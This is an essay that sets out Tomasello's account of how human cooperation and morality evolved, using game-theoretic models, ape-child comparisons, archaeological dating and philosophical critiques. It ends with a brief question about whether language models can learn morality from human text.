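# The origins of human cooperation and morality: Tomasello's account, its rivals, and whether morality can be learned from text

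## The puzzle of cooperation and the terms used to study it

Humans cooperate far more than other primates do, especially with non-relatives. They help strangers, divide goods by standards of fairness, and punish cheats who have not harmed them. Biologists, psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have tried to explain how these habits arose and how much of morality grew out of them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2018), in *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, describes human morality as a special form of cooperation. He holds that it arose in two steps, as early humans came to depend on partners to get food and later humans came to depend on a whole cultural group. He calls this dependence "interdependence".

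The difficulty for any such account goes back to Darwin. Natural selection favours traits that help an individual survive and reproduce, so a trait that uses an individual's resources to help others ought to disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates this with vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, while a silent monkey nearby gets the warning without the risk. Other things being equal, the silent monkeys should leave more offspring, and the calling should die out.

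Human cooperation needs much more explanation than alarm calls do. In *Origins of Human Cooperation*, a pair of public lectures, Tomasello (2008) described an experiment in which 18-month-old infants watched an unfamiliar adult drop a clothespin out of reach or bump into a closed cabinet with his hands full. Of 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, and almost immediately. When the adult threw the clothespin down on purpose, they did nothing. Such help takes an infant very little effort, so behavior in the ultimatum game is harder to explain. One player receives, for example, 100 euros and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger refuses, both get nothing. People usually refuse offers below about 30 euros, with some variation between cultures, so they give up as much as 30 euros to deny the other player an unfair gain. Three-year-olds who have seen how a game is played also protest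 when a puppet plays it differently, although nobody loses anything by it.

### Altruism and mutualism

In biology, altruism is behaviour that increases another organism's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and reduces the fitness of the organism that performs it. This definition does not depend on intentions, so a sterile worker ant is an extreme altruist whether or not it has motives.

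West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, classify social behaviours by their lifetime effects on the actor and the recipient. Behaviour that benefits both is mutual benefit, and behaviour that harms both is spite. Altruism benefits the recipient but harms the actor, and selfishness does the reverse. *Social semantics* also restricts the word "cooperation" to behaviour that selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. By this definition, an elephant does not cooperate with the dung beetles that feed on its dung.

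West and colleagues would reserve "mutualism" for cooperation between species, but here it has Tomasello's sense of mutual benefit among humans. Mutualism is much easier to explain than altruism, because an individual that benefits from its own act needs no other reward for it.

Tomasello matches altruism and mutualism to an old division in moral philosophy. Altruism corresponds to the morality of sympathy, in which a person puts someone else's interests ahead of their own. Mutualism corresponds to the morality of fairness, in which a person tries to balance everyone's interests, including their own. He regards fairness as the more complex of the two and possibly unique to humans. It typically arises where people could compete, such as when dividing food, and it involves a sense of obligation to the others and resentment at being treated unfairly.

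The match is an inexact analogy, because the biological terms classify acts by their consequences for reproduction, while sympathy and fairness concern motives. A hunter who mends his partner's spear out of real concern for him acts from sympathy. If both eat better as a result, the act is also mutually beneficial under West and colleagues' definitions. So an evolutionary explanation that traces helping to an advantage for the helper leaves open what the helper feels or intends. Biologists mark this difference by separating ultimate explanations, which concern a behaviour's survival value, from proximate ones, which concern the mechanism that produces it.

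### Kin, reciprocity and the choice of partners

William Hamilton gave the first rigorous solution to the problem of altruism in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that inclines its bearer to help relatives can spread through the copies that those relatives carry. The usual form of Hamilton's rule, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*, is

rb > c

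where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness, the probability that both carry a given gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2 and for full cousins 1/8. Help that costs one offspring therefore pays if it brings a sibling more than two, or a cousin more than eight. Biologists call this process kin selection. It accounts for a great deal of animal behaviour, but between strangers r is close to zero.

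Reciprocity can support cooperation between individuals who are not kin. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping benefits the helper when the recipient is likely to return the favour. The two must meet repeatedly and recognise each other, so that each can withhold help if the other cheats. In the computer tournament that Robert Axelrod and Hamilton reported in 1981, the most successful strategy was Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the other player's last move. Vampire bats may be a natural example, since they regurgitate blood for hungry companions and favour those who have recently fed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are few clear examples in other species. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) argue that reciprocity cannot explain help that people give unconditionally.

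Tomasello and colleagues' own account relies on partner choice, in which selection favors good cooperators because individuals choose them and avoid bad ones. Helpers benefit by being chosen again for joint ventures that also benefit the chooser, so nobody has to repay one sacrifice with another. Tomasello and colleagues compare the result to a market in which anyone with a poor reputation goes without partners. Chimpanzees show a rudimentary form of partner choice. In one experiment, they preferred a partner with whom they had succeeded before. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who broadly agrees with the account, observed in a comment published with it that a person excluded as a bad partner may become an enemy. A theory that relies on partner choice has to show that the benefits of choosing outweighed that risk.

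### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Game theory gives the problem a precise form. Most discussions begin from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses, the first player earns:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
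| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns one point more. Two players who reason this way get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

The same arithmetic holds for a population of animals with fixed habits. If they pair up at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, and defectors score one point more on average. Cooperators can do better than defectors only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. With these payoffs, a cooperator's probability of having a cooperative partner must exceed a defector's by more than 0.5. The result is the same whether relatives live close together or cooperators seek each other out, so kin selection and partner choice solve the same problem in this respect.

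The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all keep to their posts if they are to catch a deer, and who are tempted away by a passing hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone but not a stag. Suppose that a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 2, and a failed stag hunt nothing:

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
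| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |

Nobody gains here by letting down a cooperating partner, because a hunter does best to choose whatever the partner chooses, stag or hare. Hunting stag together and each hunting hare are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone. Which one the players choose depends on trust. If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 2 for certain, so the stag is the better choice only when 4p > 2, or p > 0.5. Cooperation requires more confidence in the partner when the hare is worth more. Skyrms sets the hare at 3, for example, and then p must be above 0.75.

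Cooperation is harder still in larger groups. Suppose that ten hunters must all hold their posts, that each decides independently, and that the payoffs are those in the table. A hunter then does better by staying only if each of the other nine is at least about 93 per cent likely to stay. David Hume made the same point when he wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never will.

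Tomasello and colleagues consider the Stag Hunt the better model of most real cooperation, and the Prisoner's Dilemma a special case. They define a Stag Hunt by three conditions: individuals must collaborate to get the benefit, the benefit exceeds anything they could get alone, and they must give up or risk their solo alternatives to try. On this view, an evolutionary theory has to explain how partners become confident enough in each other to act together, rather than why individuals make sacrifices. Sterelny doubts that early foraging was ever so free of conflict, because even when a hunt needs every hunter, each would prefer that someone else take the most dangerous position, such as the one closest to a leopard.

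Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 probability of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Some players always defect. Others follow a "trigger" strategy and cooperate until the partner defects, then never again. Two trigger players get 3 each per round, for an average total of 7.5. A defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7, while the trigger player averages 4. Two defectors average 5 each. The best reply to a trigger player is therefore to play trigger, and the best reply to a defector is still to defect, as in a Stag Hunt. With these figures, playing trigger has the higher expected payoff if the partner is a trigger player with probability above two thirds. Players no longer gain by exploiting a trigger player, but they still need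 to trust that their partner will cooperate.

It is not obvious how that trust could start. In the standard evolutionary models that Skyrms reviews, a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare. If individuals occasionally switch by chance, the population can shift either way, but with his payoffs it still spends almost all its time hunting hare. The outcome changed when he and Robin Pemantle let individuals learn whom to interact with. Stag hunters came to associate with each other and prospered, and when hare hunters occasionally copied whoever was doing best, they slowly became stag hunters. This works when individuals change partners faster than they change what they hunt. If they respond only to the last partner they met, the population splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who don't interact with each other. Partner choice can start cooperation in a model, but a theory of human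 origins would have to show that our ancestors met the model's conditions.

### Comparing apes with young children

Motives and habits of choosing partners leave few fossil or archaeological traces, so much of the evidence comes from living subjects. Tomasello and colleagues compare how great apes and young children behave in similar tasks. They use the apes as a model of the last common ancestor of humans and other apes. They test young children, who have not yet absorbed most of their culture's rules, because a difference between adults and chimpanzees might be due entirely to upbringing.

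If children and apes behave alike, both most likely inherited the behaviour. For example, three chimpanzees raised by humans fetched out-of-reach objects for a person much as the infants did, and Tomasello took this as a sign that human culture does not create this kind of helping. If only the children show a behaviour, it probably evolved after the human line separated from that of other apes. Twelve-month-old infants, for instance, will point to show an adult where a lost object is, while apes in Tomasello's studies pointed reliably only when they stood to gain.

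The first weakness of the method is that living apes are not our ancestors. The human line split from theirs around 6 million years ago, and both have evolved since. Tomasello calls chimpanzees and bonobos only "the closest thing we have to models" of the common ancestor. The two species also differ. Bonobos are more tolerant around food than chimpanzees and cooperate better to obtain food that one animal could monopolise. If the common ancestor was more like a bonobo, human cooperation would have required less evolutionary change. And when apes lack something that children have, the comparison alone cannot rule out that the ancestor had it and the apes' line lost it.

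The other weakness is that the order of children's development need not repeat the order of evolution. Children collaborate with particular partners before they take part in social norms, and Tomasello and colleagues treat this as a hint that evolution followed the same order. But they allow that children may logically have to learn to collaborate first, in which case they would show this sequence whatever had happened in prehistory.

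In another comment on the article, the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes used the argument from timing against Tomasello and colleagues. She wrote that children are eager for joint activity long before they can forage, which suggests that the trait first served infants who had to win the attention of several carers. Tomasello and colleagues answered that traits useful to adults often begin to develop in childhood. The reply is fair, but it weakens their own inference, because they concede that the age at which a trait appears is a poor guide to what it evolved for. They call their account speculative. Comparisons between children and apes can establish how the two differ now, but claims about how those differences evolved need further argument.

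### Why text enters the question

The origins of morality have recently become a practical concern because language models, the AI systems that produce text, learn largely from human writing. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. In post-training, they shape its behavior by training it further on chosen examples, ratings or task rewards. Whatever a model learns about right and wrong in pretraining comes from what people have written down, such as their rules, quarrels, excuses and verdicts. If human morality grew out of the need for partners, those writings preserve the resulting morality but not the need that produced it, and a model might learn to give morally appropriate answers without giving them for the morally relevant reasons. If people instead acquire most of their morality from their culture, in large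 part through language, text may contain much more of what a learner needs.

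## Tomasello's first step: depending on partners for food

Tomasello and colleagues call their account the interdependence hypothesis. In its first step, early humans could no longer feed themselves alone, so each individual had a direct interest in having partners who hunted well and stayed healthy.

### From apes to foragers who needed each other

Chimpanzees and bonobos look for food in small parties, but each animal gathers and eats its own. Fruit is spread through a tree, so everyone gets some by scrambling for it. When one animal can monopolise a food, the dominant animal usually takes it. Apes do not carry food back to a central place to feed others. The closest they come to foraging together is when some groups of chimpanzees hunt red colobus monkeys. A few males surround a monkey, one catches it, and the others crowd around him and pull at the carcass until they get some meat. Tomasello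 infers that the last common ancestor of humans and other apes was sociable but fed itself individually, and that it cooperated mainly to compete, by grooming and sharing food with friends who would support it in fights.

For about 4 million years after the split from other apes, the human line consisted of upright apes with ape-sized brains. The genus *Homo* appeared about 2 million years ago, with larger brains and better stone tools. The climate was becoming cooler and drier, open country was spreading, and ground-living monkeys such as baboons began to compete with *Homo* for plant food. One possible response was to scavenge other animals' kills, which required several individuals because other carnivores wanted the same carcasses.

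In Tomasello's scenario, scavenging later gave way to hunting and gathering in small parties. This foraging became obligate, meaning that individuals got most of their food from it and could not survive without it. The rest of his argument depends on this need for partners, which chimpanzees do not share. A chimpanzee that misses a monkey hunt can still eat figs, but an early human whom nobody would accept as a partner went hungry.

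His dates for the change vary. The 2012 article tentatively links active collaborative foraging to *Homo heidelbergensis* about 800,000 years ago, and cites evidence that people brought large prey back to a home base between 400,000 and 200,000 years ago. The 2018 summary gives the same species as the best guess but places it about 400,000 years ago. Protevi's *Outline of Michael Tomasello, A Natural History of Human Morality*, a teaching outline of Tomasello's 2016 book, has an even wider range, dating early humans from 400,000 to 150,000 years ago in one place and from 2 million years ago in another. A gradual change need not have a sharp starting date, but a range this wide makes the scenario hard to test against particular finds.

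### Three problems of foraging together

Individuals who forage together must agree to try, do the work, and divide the food, and cooperation can fail at any of these steps. Tomasello and colleagues use the Stag Hunt as their model and compare how chimpanzees and humans handle each step.

A hunter who expects to get no meat has little reason to hunt again, so the partners need some way to share. Chimpanzees settle most conflicts over food by dominance, and in experiments this made subordinates less willing to cooperate. Chimpanzees still hunt monkeys together because dominant chimpanzees do not normally take small pieces of food that a subordinate already holds, and because no captor can defend a whole carcass against several hungry companions.

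The proposed solution for early humans began with tolerance. Individuals who could eat peacefully beside others at a carcass did better than those who could not. If one of them tried to keep all the meat, the others drove him off and avoided him later. This needed little new behaviour, because a group that could chase other species from a carcass could also chase away a greedy companion. Hunter-gatherers today routinely share food on the spot without harassment, and they almost always carry large amounts back to camp for people who took no part in getting it.

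Partners must also decide together to go. A chimpanzee usually sets off after the better food without checking that anyone will follow. This makes sense for an animal that loses little if the hunt fails. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys more often in the rainy season, when fruit is more plentiful, perhaps because they then lose less if a hunt fails.

Tomasello and colleagues suppose that early humans' alternatives had become too valuable to abandon without knowing what a partner would do, so they benefited from communicating first. Partners formed a joint goal, knew that they shared it, and committed themselves to it until both had their reward. They also came to see the hunt as a set of roles that either could fill. Those who communicated and coordinated well made success more likely, so others chose them more often. In this way selection improved human communication, from pointing and pantomime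 to language.

The third problem is free riding, or sharing in the benefits of a joint effort without contributing to it. In a party of two or three that needs every member, no one can free ride, because a hunter who holds back goes hungry too. Tomasello and colleagues illustrate this with two thieves, one who can pick locks and one who can crack safes, who can get food only by working together. The police cannot turn them against each other by offering to release one, since a thief released alone would starve.

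When more hunters are present than a hunt needs, some may be tempted to let others do the work and still take a share. Chimpanzees seem to do little or nothing to prevent this free riding. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, 83 per cent of the bystanders at monkey hunts got at least some meat, and at Gombe in Tanzania bystanders got more than hunters did. On Tomasello's account, humans control free riders by choosing their partners and sometimes by punishing, so everyone has a reason to care about how others judge them.

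Sterelny thinks that free riding was a serious problem from the start. A party that needs every member is fragile, because one mistake or failure of nerve ruins the hunt. If a hunt needs three hunters and each does his part nine times out of ten, a party of three succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth hunter raises this to about 95 per cent, but then any one of the four can keep out of danger and still expect to eat most of the time. Parties large enough to be reliable were therefore open to free riders, and Sterelny concludes that sanctions must have existed almost from the beginning.

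Tomasello and colleagues replied that at an early stage, the benefits of cooperation and the partners' dependence on each other would have made any free-rider problem minor. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the work was. In the example, a hunter who holds back lowers the party's chance of success from 95 to 73 per cent. That drop is a strong reason to take part if the hunter risks a bruise, but a much weaker one if the hunter risks death. The reply is therefore least convincing for large and dangerous prey, which hunters most needed partners to kill.

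### Whether early foraging was a Stag Hunt

Two of the published comments question the model itself. The anthropologist Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees at Gombe and at Kanyawara in Uganda, argues that even their monkey hunts are simpler than a Stag Hunt. A chimpanzee that joins a hunt gives up almost nothing, because the fruit will still be there if the hunt fails. Gilby proposes "by-product mutualism", in which each male hunts for himself and his efforts happen to improve the others' chances. At both sites, hunts were significantly more likely when at least one of two particular males was present. Once such a male attacks, the monkeys' defences weaken and joining in becomes easier for the rest. The result can look like separate roles, such as chasing and blocking, although the animals share no goal.

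Tomasello and colleagues answered that they use the Stag Hunt as a metaphor. The "hare" that a chimpanzee gives up might be energy, safety, or time for mating or rest. They add that their model appears to differ from Gilby's only in specifying what the individual gives up. This defence makes the model much less informative. Almost any joint activity takes some energy, so nearly everything animals do together could count as a Stag Hunt. The difference between humans and chimpanzees then has to lie in how much each lost when an attempt failed. But Gilby's objection does little to weaken the account of humans, because he agrees that chimpanzees can coordinate a hunt without aiming to, which is the contrast with humans that Tomasello wants to draw.

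Hawkes raised the same doubt about human ancestors. She wrote that a thought experiment should at least specify the alternatives it imagines, and she asked what the stag and the hare were supposed to be. A scavenger who arrives after the predators have left usually finds only marrow and brains, which do not have to be hunted. Living foragers in the dry African tropics hunt big game alone. She accepted that bows and arrows have probably changed the payoffs but thought these foragers could still teach us something about earlier hunting.

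In reply, Tomasello and colleagues pointed to small groups that hunted healthy adult deer and wild cattle in the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago. The practice was well established later. They suggested that defending a carcass against competitors could have the same structure. They attribute today's solitary hunting to projectile weapons, which in their view spread within the past 40,000 years and made large prey less risky to pursue. They also cite the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who get more food from a joint hunt than from fishing alone, but at greater risk.

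The whale hunters show that people sometimes face a Stag Hunt when they get food. But they already have norms for sharing the catch, so they are a poor guide to the first humans who hunted together. Hawkes's request is still largely unmet for early *Homo*, because the reply names plausible candidates for the stag but does not establish what a hunter would have eaten if he had stayed away.

### Why dependence leads to helping outside the hunt

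During a hunt, helping a partner pays immediately, because it improves the chance of success for both. Ache foragers in Paraguay give their hunting partners weapons, clear trails for them, repair their equipment and carry their children. Help between hunts is harder to explain. Tomasello and colleagues account for it with a rule that Gilbert Roberts worked out in 2005. An individual should help when

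s × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and s is the helper's stake in the recipient. The stake measures how much of the recipient's benefit returns to the helper because the recipient remains available as a partner. The rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin, with the stake in place of relatedness.

Suppose an act of help is worth 5 to the recipient and the helper loses 1 by giving it. With a stake of 0.3, the helper gets back 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and so gains overall. With a stake of 0.1, the helper gets back only 0.5, which is a net loss. The break-even point is a stake of 0.2. The rule therefore predicts that helpers will be selective and help those they expect to need.

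Unlike reciprocity, helping based on a stake does not require the recipient to return the favour. The helper gains from something the recipient will want to do anyway, such as hunting together, which benefits them both. The recipient need not know about the help. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of organisms that gain by protecting a tree that shades them, although the tree cannot detect what they do. Tomasello and colleagues therefore think that a stake can explain unconditional help.

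Barclay and a colleague had earlier tested the idea in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments where one player could sometimes help the other anonymously. People were more willing to help a cooperative partner if the help kept that partner in the experiment than if it merely raised the partner's payoff. They made no such distinction for partners who had defected. So people today consider their stake in a partner, at least in a game. But these partners were already exchanging favours, so a stake can arise from reciprocity, without shared foraging.

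The rule also allows free riding, because a stake makes helping worthwhile when nobody else will do it but does not determine who helps. Suppose that five people each have a stake of 0.3 in a sick hunter and that any one of them can nurse him back to health, with the same cost and benefit as before. If one does so, each of the five gains 1.5, but the nurse's net gain is only 0.5 after subtracting the cost of 1. Each would rather nurse him than let him die, but would prefer that someone else did it. Tomasello and colleagues accept this but reply that kin selection has the same weakness, since a person also does best if somebody else rescues their brother.

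Barclay's model raises a more serious difficulty, because a stake depends on how hard the partner is to replace. In the model, two partners cooperate in repeated rounds. Each round is worth b − c to each of them, and the partnership continues after each round with probability w, so on average it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds. One partner can pay a cost a to raise the other's chance of remaining available by Δw. If the other becomes unavailable anyway, the helper finds an equally good replacement with probability f. When nobody sees the help, it pays only if

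(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

Suppose that each round is worth 2, that w is 0.8, and that help raises the partner's chance of remaining available by 0.1. The partnership lasts five rounds on average and is worth 10. If the partner is irreplaceable, unseen help is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the chance of a replacement is 0.75, it is worth only 0.25. Help that sets the helper back 0.5 is therefore a net gain in the first case and a net loss in the second.

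Being watched reverses the effect. If onlookers treat a failure to help as a defection and stop cooperating, helping is worth 9 when there is no replacement partner and 9.75 when the chance of finding one is 0.75. A good impression is worth more when an onlooker may become the next partner.

Tomasello's account relies on both partner choice and individuals' stake in their partners' welfare, and the two are in tension. Individuals need alternatives to choose between partners, but the more alternatives they have, the less they lose if a partner comes to harm. Partner choice and large stakes might have coexisted to some extent in small groups of early humans, if bad partners were easy to leave and good ones were hard to replace. Others would also have seen much of the helping in these groups, but selection for visible help could favour individuals who help only when watched. The account therefore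 needs good partners to have been scarce in order to explain a concern for partners that does not depend on an audience.

### Archaeological evidence for the dates

Sterelny places collaboration over meat earlier than organised hunting. Lions get much of their food by driving other predators off kills, and he suggests that bands of *Homo erectus* with crude spears and good throwing arms could have done the same to leopards. A leopard guarding a kill is a stationary target and cannot risk an injury. The band would only have had to stay close together, make a lot of noise and throw hard. Tomasello and colleagues agree that scavenging contributed to human cooperation. But if Sterelny is right, early humans may have depended on companions for meat long before they needed joint goals or separate roles. Dependence alone would then not explain the new psychology, and Tomasello's account would have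 to rely more on the later and harder problem of coordination.

Recent archaeology adds evidence that early humans ate large animals. Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)*, trace early humans' use of very large animals there. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, a 2025 paper on the origins of fire use, cites analyses that portray *Homo erectus* in East Africa as a habitual hunter of large prey. This would put big-game hunting well before 400,000 years ago. An elephant provides far more meat than one individual can eat, so some sharing is likely. But butchered bones alone do not show that the butchers planned a hunt together or would have starved without one.

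The wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, a famous piece of evidence for the period around 400,000 years ago, have turned out to be much younger. Archaeologists found them among the remains of more than 50 butchered horses, which hunters had repeatedly ambushed on a lakeshore. Researchers first estimated that the site was about 400,000 years old, then about 300,000, and associated it with *Homo heidelbergensis*. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) dated fossils from the spear layer itself. Living organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, which slowly turn into right-handed ones after death. The team measured how far this change had gone in the shell lids of four freshwater snails and compared the results with sites of known age. They concluded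 that the spears are about 200,000 years old and belonged to Neanderthals.

Hutson and colleagues think that hunters began to specialise regularly in a single species around this time, and that this kind of success required close collaboration. Reindeer bones from a cave in France and bison bones from one in Spain may come from earlier cases, but these deposits have a more complicated history, so separate hunts are hard to identify.

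Tomasello's date could still be right despite the new date for Schöningen, because hunters could have collaborated much earlier without leaving such a well-preserved site. But Schöningen no longer supports the date and species he names. Some of the clearest evidence of collaborative hunting now comes from Neanderthals, who evolved in western Eurasia while the ancestors of modern humans were evolving in Africa. Both lines may have inherited such hunting from *Homo heidelbergensis*, their probable common ancestor, which would fit his scenario well. If each line developed it separately, Schöningen provides little evidence of how modern humans became dependent on their partners.

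## From joint projects to obligation between partners

A hunter with a stake in his partner has a reason to keep him fed and healthy. This may explain sympathy, but not why the hunter would feel that he owes his partner anything. He might look after his partner the way he looks after his spear. Tomasello derives fairness and obligation from how partners in a joint hunt understand what they are doing. Together with sympathy, these make up what he calls second-personal morality, which holds between particular partners who deal with each other face to face.

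### From a shared goal to equal shares

Tomasello's example is an antelope hunt with a chaser and a spearer. Suppose the chaser drives the animal towards a thicket where the spearer is waiting. Each wants the two of them to catch it together, and each knows the other wants this too. They attend to the same antelope, but each has his own job and his own view of the hunt. Tomasello calls this combination of a shared goal and separate roles "joint intentionality".

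Behaviour alone does not reveal a shared goal. Tomasello illustrates this in *Response to commentators* (2018) with an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain, people in a park all run to the same shelter, each to stay dry. Dancers whose performance requires them to meet at the shelter make the same movements, but they are doing something together.

After several hunts, the partners know how each job has to be done. The spearer must keep still until the antelope is close, for example, and the chaser must not turn it too early. Tomasello calls these standards role ideals and considers them the first norms that humans shared. They are impartial in that they apply to whoever fills the role. If the chaser complains that the spearer moved too soon, he has to accept the same complaint if he makes that mistake after they swap roles. At this stage, though, the "must" is only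 practical, as in "a spear must be sharp."

The partners also come to see that the hunt needs both of them, that either could do either job, and that the same standards would apply to both. Tomasello calls this recognition self-other equivalence, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It is a belief about the situation and does not make anyone generous. The spearer may want the whole antelope, and may even take it, but he cannot honestly think he deserves more than the chaser. Tomasello concludes that the partners regard themselves as equally deserving of the meat.

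This step is less secure than it looks, because it moves from how the partners got the meat to how they should divide it. In a comment on a later article by Tomasello, the philosopher Stephen Darwall pointed out that partners often differ in ability and contribution, yet we still think they have equal claims. If the spearer could also chase but the chaser could not throw, the two would not be interchangeable, and the spearer could bargain for a larger share. Most people today would still say that the chaser deserved a fair share. Darwall concludes that this equality is moral and that cooperation presupposes it. If he is right, the partners must already regard each other as equals, and the facts about their roles cannot fully explain why they do.

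Now suppose a third man, who slept through the hunt, arrives at the carcass. He is as hungry as the others, but he did nothing to catch the antelope, so they think he deserves none of it. Tomasello considers this exclusion essential, because the idea of deserving something requires a contrast with people who do not deserve it. The philosopher Neil Roughley saw the exclusion as a limitation that morality had to overcome. Tomasello replied that it helps explain why people still treat members of their own group better than outsiders. But deserving a share through work cannot be the only rule for sharing, since present-day hunter-gatherers regularly carry meat back to people who stayed in camp.

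### Commitment, protest and guilt

When the chaser sets out, he risks running all morning only to find that the spearer has gone after a hare. The partners can reduce this risk with a joint commitment, an explicit or implicit agreement to see the task through. On Tomasello's account, each pledges to do his job properly and to divide the meat fairly. Each also accepts, usually without saying so, that he will deserve blame if he lets the other down.

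Suppose the spearer leaves the thicket to gather honey and the antelope escapes. The chaser could find another partner, or he could protest and give the spearer a chance to do better of his own accord. In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) treats such protest as a distinctively human form of partner control, which means trying to improve a partner instead of replacing him. The threat of replacement remains, but the chaser is also appealing to a standard that both men accepted, so his protest expresses more than annoyance.

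The spearer may offer an excuse, for example that a snake drove him out of the thicket. In doing so, he still accepts the standard and denies only that he is to blame for breaking it. If he has no excuse, he can apologise. If he does neither, he damages his "cooperative identity", Tomasello's term for his standing as a partner in other people's eyes and his own. He could have avoided the quarrel by asking to be released before he left. Tomasello finds early versions of these behaviours in three-year-olds who have agreed to play a game together.

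When the spearer accepts that the protest is deserved, he joins the chaser in condemning himself. In this account, guilt is the same judgement made inwardly, so the spearer can feel guilty even if the chaser never learns why the antelope got away.

### What Tomasello takes from philosophers and what he changes

The notion of joint commitment comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. In her analysis, people who are jointly committed to something have the standing to make demands of one another and to rebuke anyone who fails to conform. She does not regard this standing as moral. Tomasello calls her position "baffling". He argues that inviting someone to rely on you and then abandoning them does them harm, and that nothing is more central to morality than harm.

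That reply fits the antelope hunt well, because the chaser loses a morning's food, but it fits less well when the joint project is wrong. The psychologist Melanie Killen objected that people can cooperate to rob a bank. Tomasello answered that there is honour among thieves, and that he is describing the moral psychology of cooperating groups from their members' point of view without approving of what they do. Gilbert can accept that the robbers are bound to each other and still deny that they have any moral duty to go through with the robbery.

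Tomasello takes from Darwall the idea that obligations to particular people consist of demands that those people are entitled to make. If I promise you something, my obligation to do it and your right to expect it are two sides of one relation. Hume instead held that people feel obliged to keep promises and respect property because they approve of rules that serve society. Darwall builds on P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that such approval is too detached to capture how people deal with each other. People resent bad treatment, are grateful for good treatment, and expect a response. Darwall thinks a person can deal with others in this way only if he can make demands, judge whether they are warranted and apply them to himself.

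Tomasello thinks Darwall leaves the origin of these abilities unexplained. A psychologist also needs to know why humans came to resent and blame each other, why they care about being blamed, and why they accept some blame as legitimate. Tomasello traces all three to collaboration, arguing that partners become able to hold each other to account by working together, before their society has any general conventions about promises or property.

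Darwall objects that this puts things in the wrong order. He argues that an agreement can bind the spearer only if people already ought to keep their agreements, and that it would have been wrong for the chaser to drag him along by force even before they had agreed to anything. Tomasello replies that a sense of obligation is a sense of what partners expect of someone in one's position, and he asks what is not psychological about that. The two are partly answering different questions, since people can feel obliged when they are not. Darwall wants to know what makes an obligation genuine, and Tomasello wants to know why people feel obliged.

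### A "we" that regulates "me"

The 2020 article begins with two features that a theory of obligation has to explain. The first is obligation's demanding force, which Tomasello sums up as "I don't want to, but I have to." Most basic motives attract people to something, but obligation pushes them. The second is that obligation is typically tied to agreements and promises, and when someone breaks one, the injured party protests and the offender apologises or makes excuses.

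Tomasello traces the demanding force of obligation to two abilities that humans share with other primates. One is practical reasoning about goals. An ape that wants an apple feels pressure to climb the tree, and the spearer who wants an antelope feels pressure to stay in the thicket. But the spearer also wants his partnership with the chaser to last, and it will last only if he treats the chaser as they both expect. Tomasello calls this cooperative rationality.

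The other ability is self-regulation, in which an animal monitors and adjusts what it does. On this account, humans also monitor themselves from the standpoint of the partnership. When the spearer is tempted by the honey, he judges himself by standards he shares with the chaser, and gives that judgement more weight than his own wish. Tomasello writes this as "we > me". Each partner does the judging himself, so the "we" need not be a separate mind.

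The demand feels coercive because the spearer, if he leaves, can no longer think of himself as a good partner. Tomasello follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that obligation is always a reaction to a threatened loss of identity. He therefore classes obligation as a self-conscious motivation, closely related to guilt. He extends the same explanation to cultural groups, whose members judge themselves by norms they regard as their own.

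The theory also rejects simple reciprocity as the source of obligation. Someone who receives a favour may return it out of gratitude rather than obligation. According to Tomasello, young children who fail to reciprocate typically do not apologise or make excuses. In his account, an exchange of favours creates an obligation only if both sides see it as an arrangement they have made and regulate together.

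The description of obligation as a push is probably too narrow. In another published comment, the philosopher David Olbrich described someone who refuses to betray their spouse and finds that they are unable to. This person meets an obligation without feeling coerced. The psychologist Emma Buchtel reported that adults more influenced by Confucian cultures were more likely to associate an obligation to help with positive emotions. Tomasello accepted that people may aspire to meet a standard as well as feel bound by it, and left the relation between the two for future research.

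### Obligation or concern for reputation?

A hunter who cared only about his future meals would do almost everything described so far. He would stay in the thicket, divide the meat and apologise for his mistakes, because others would stop hunting with him if he did not. Barclay and two colleagues took roughly this view in a comment on the 2020 article, writing that a feeling of obligation arises whenever a failure to act would have negative social consequences. If they are right, the theory does not need a "we" to explain obligation.

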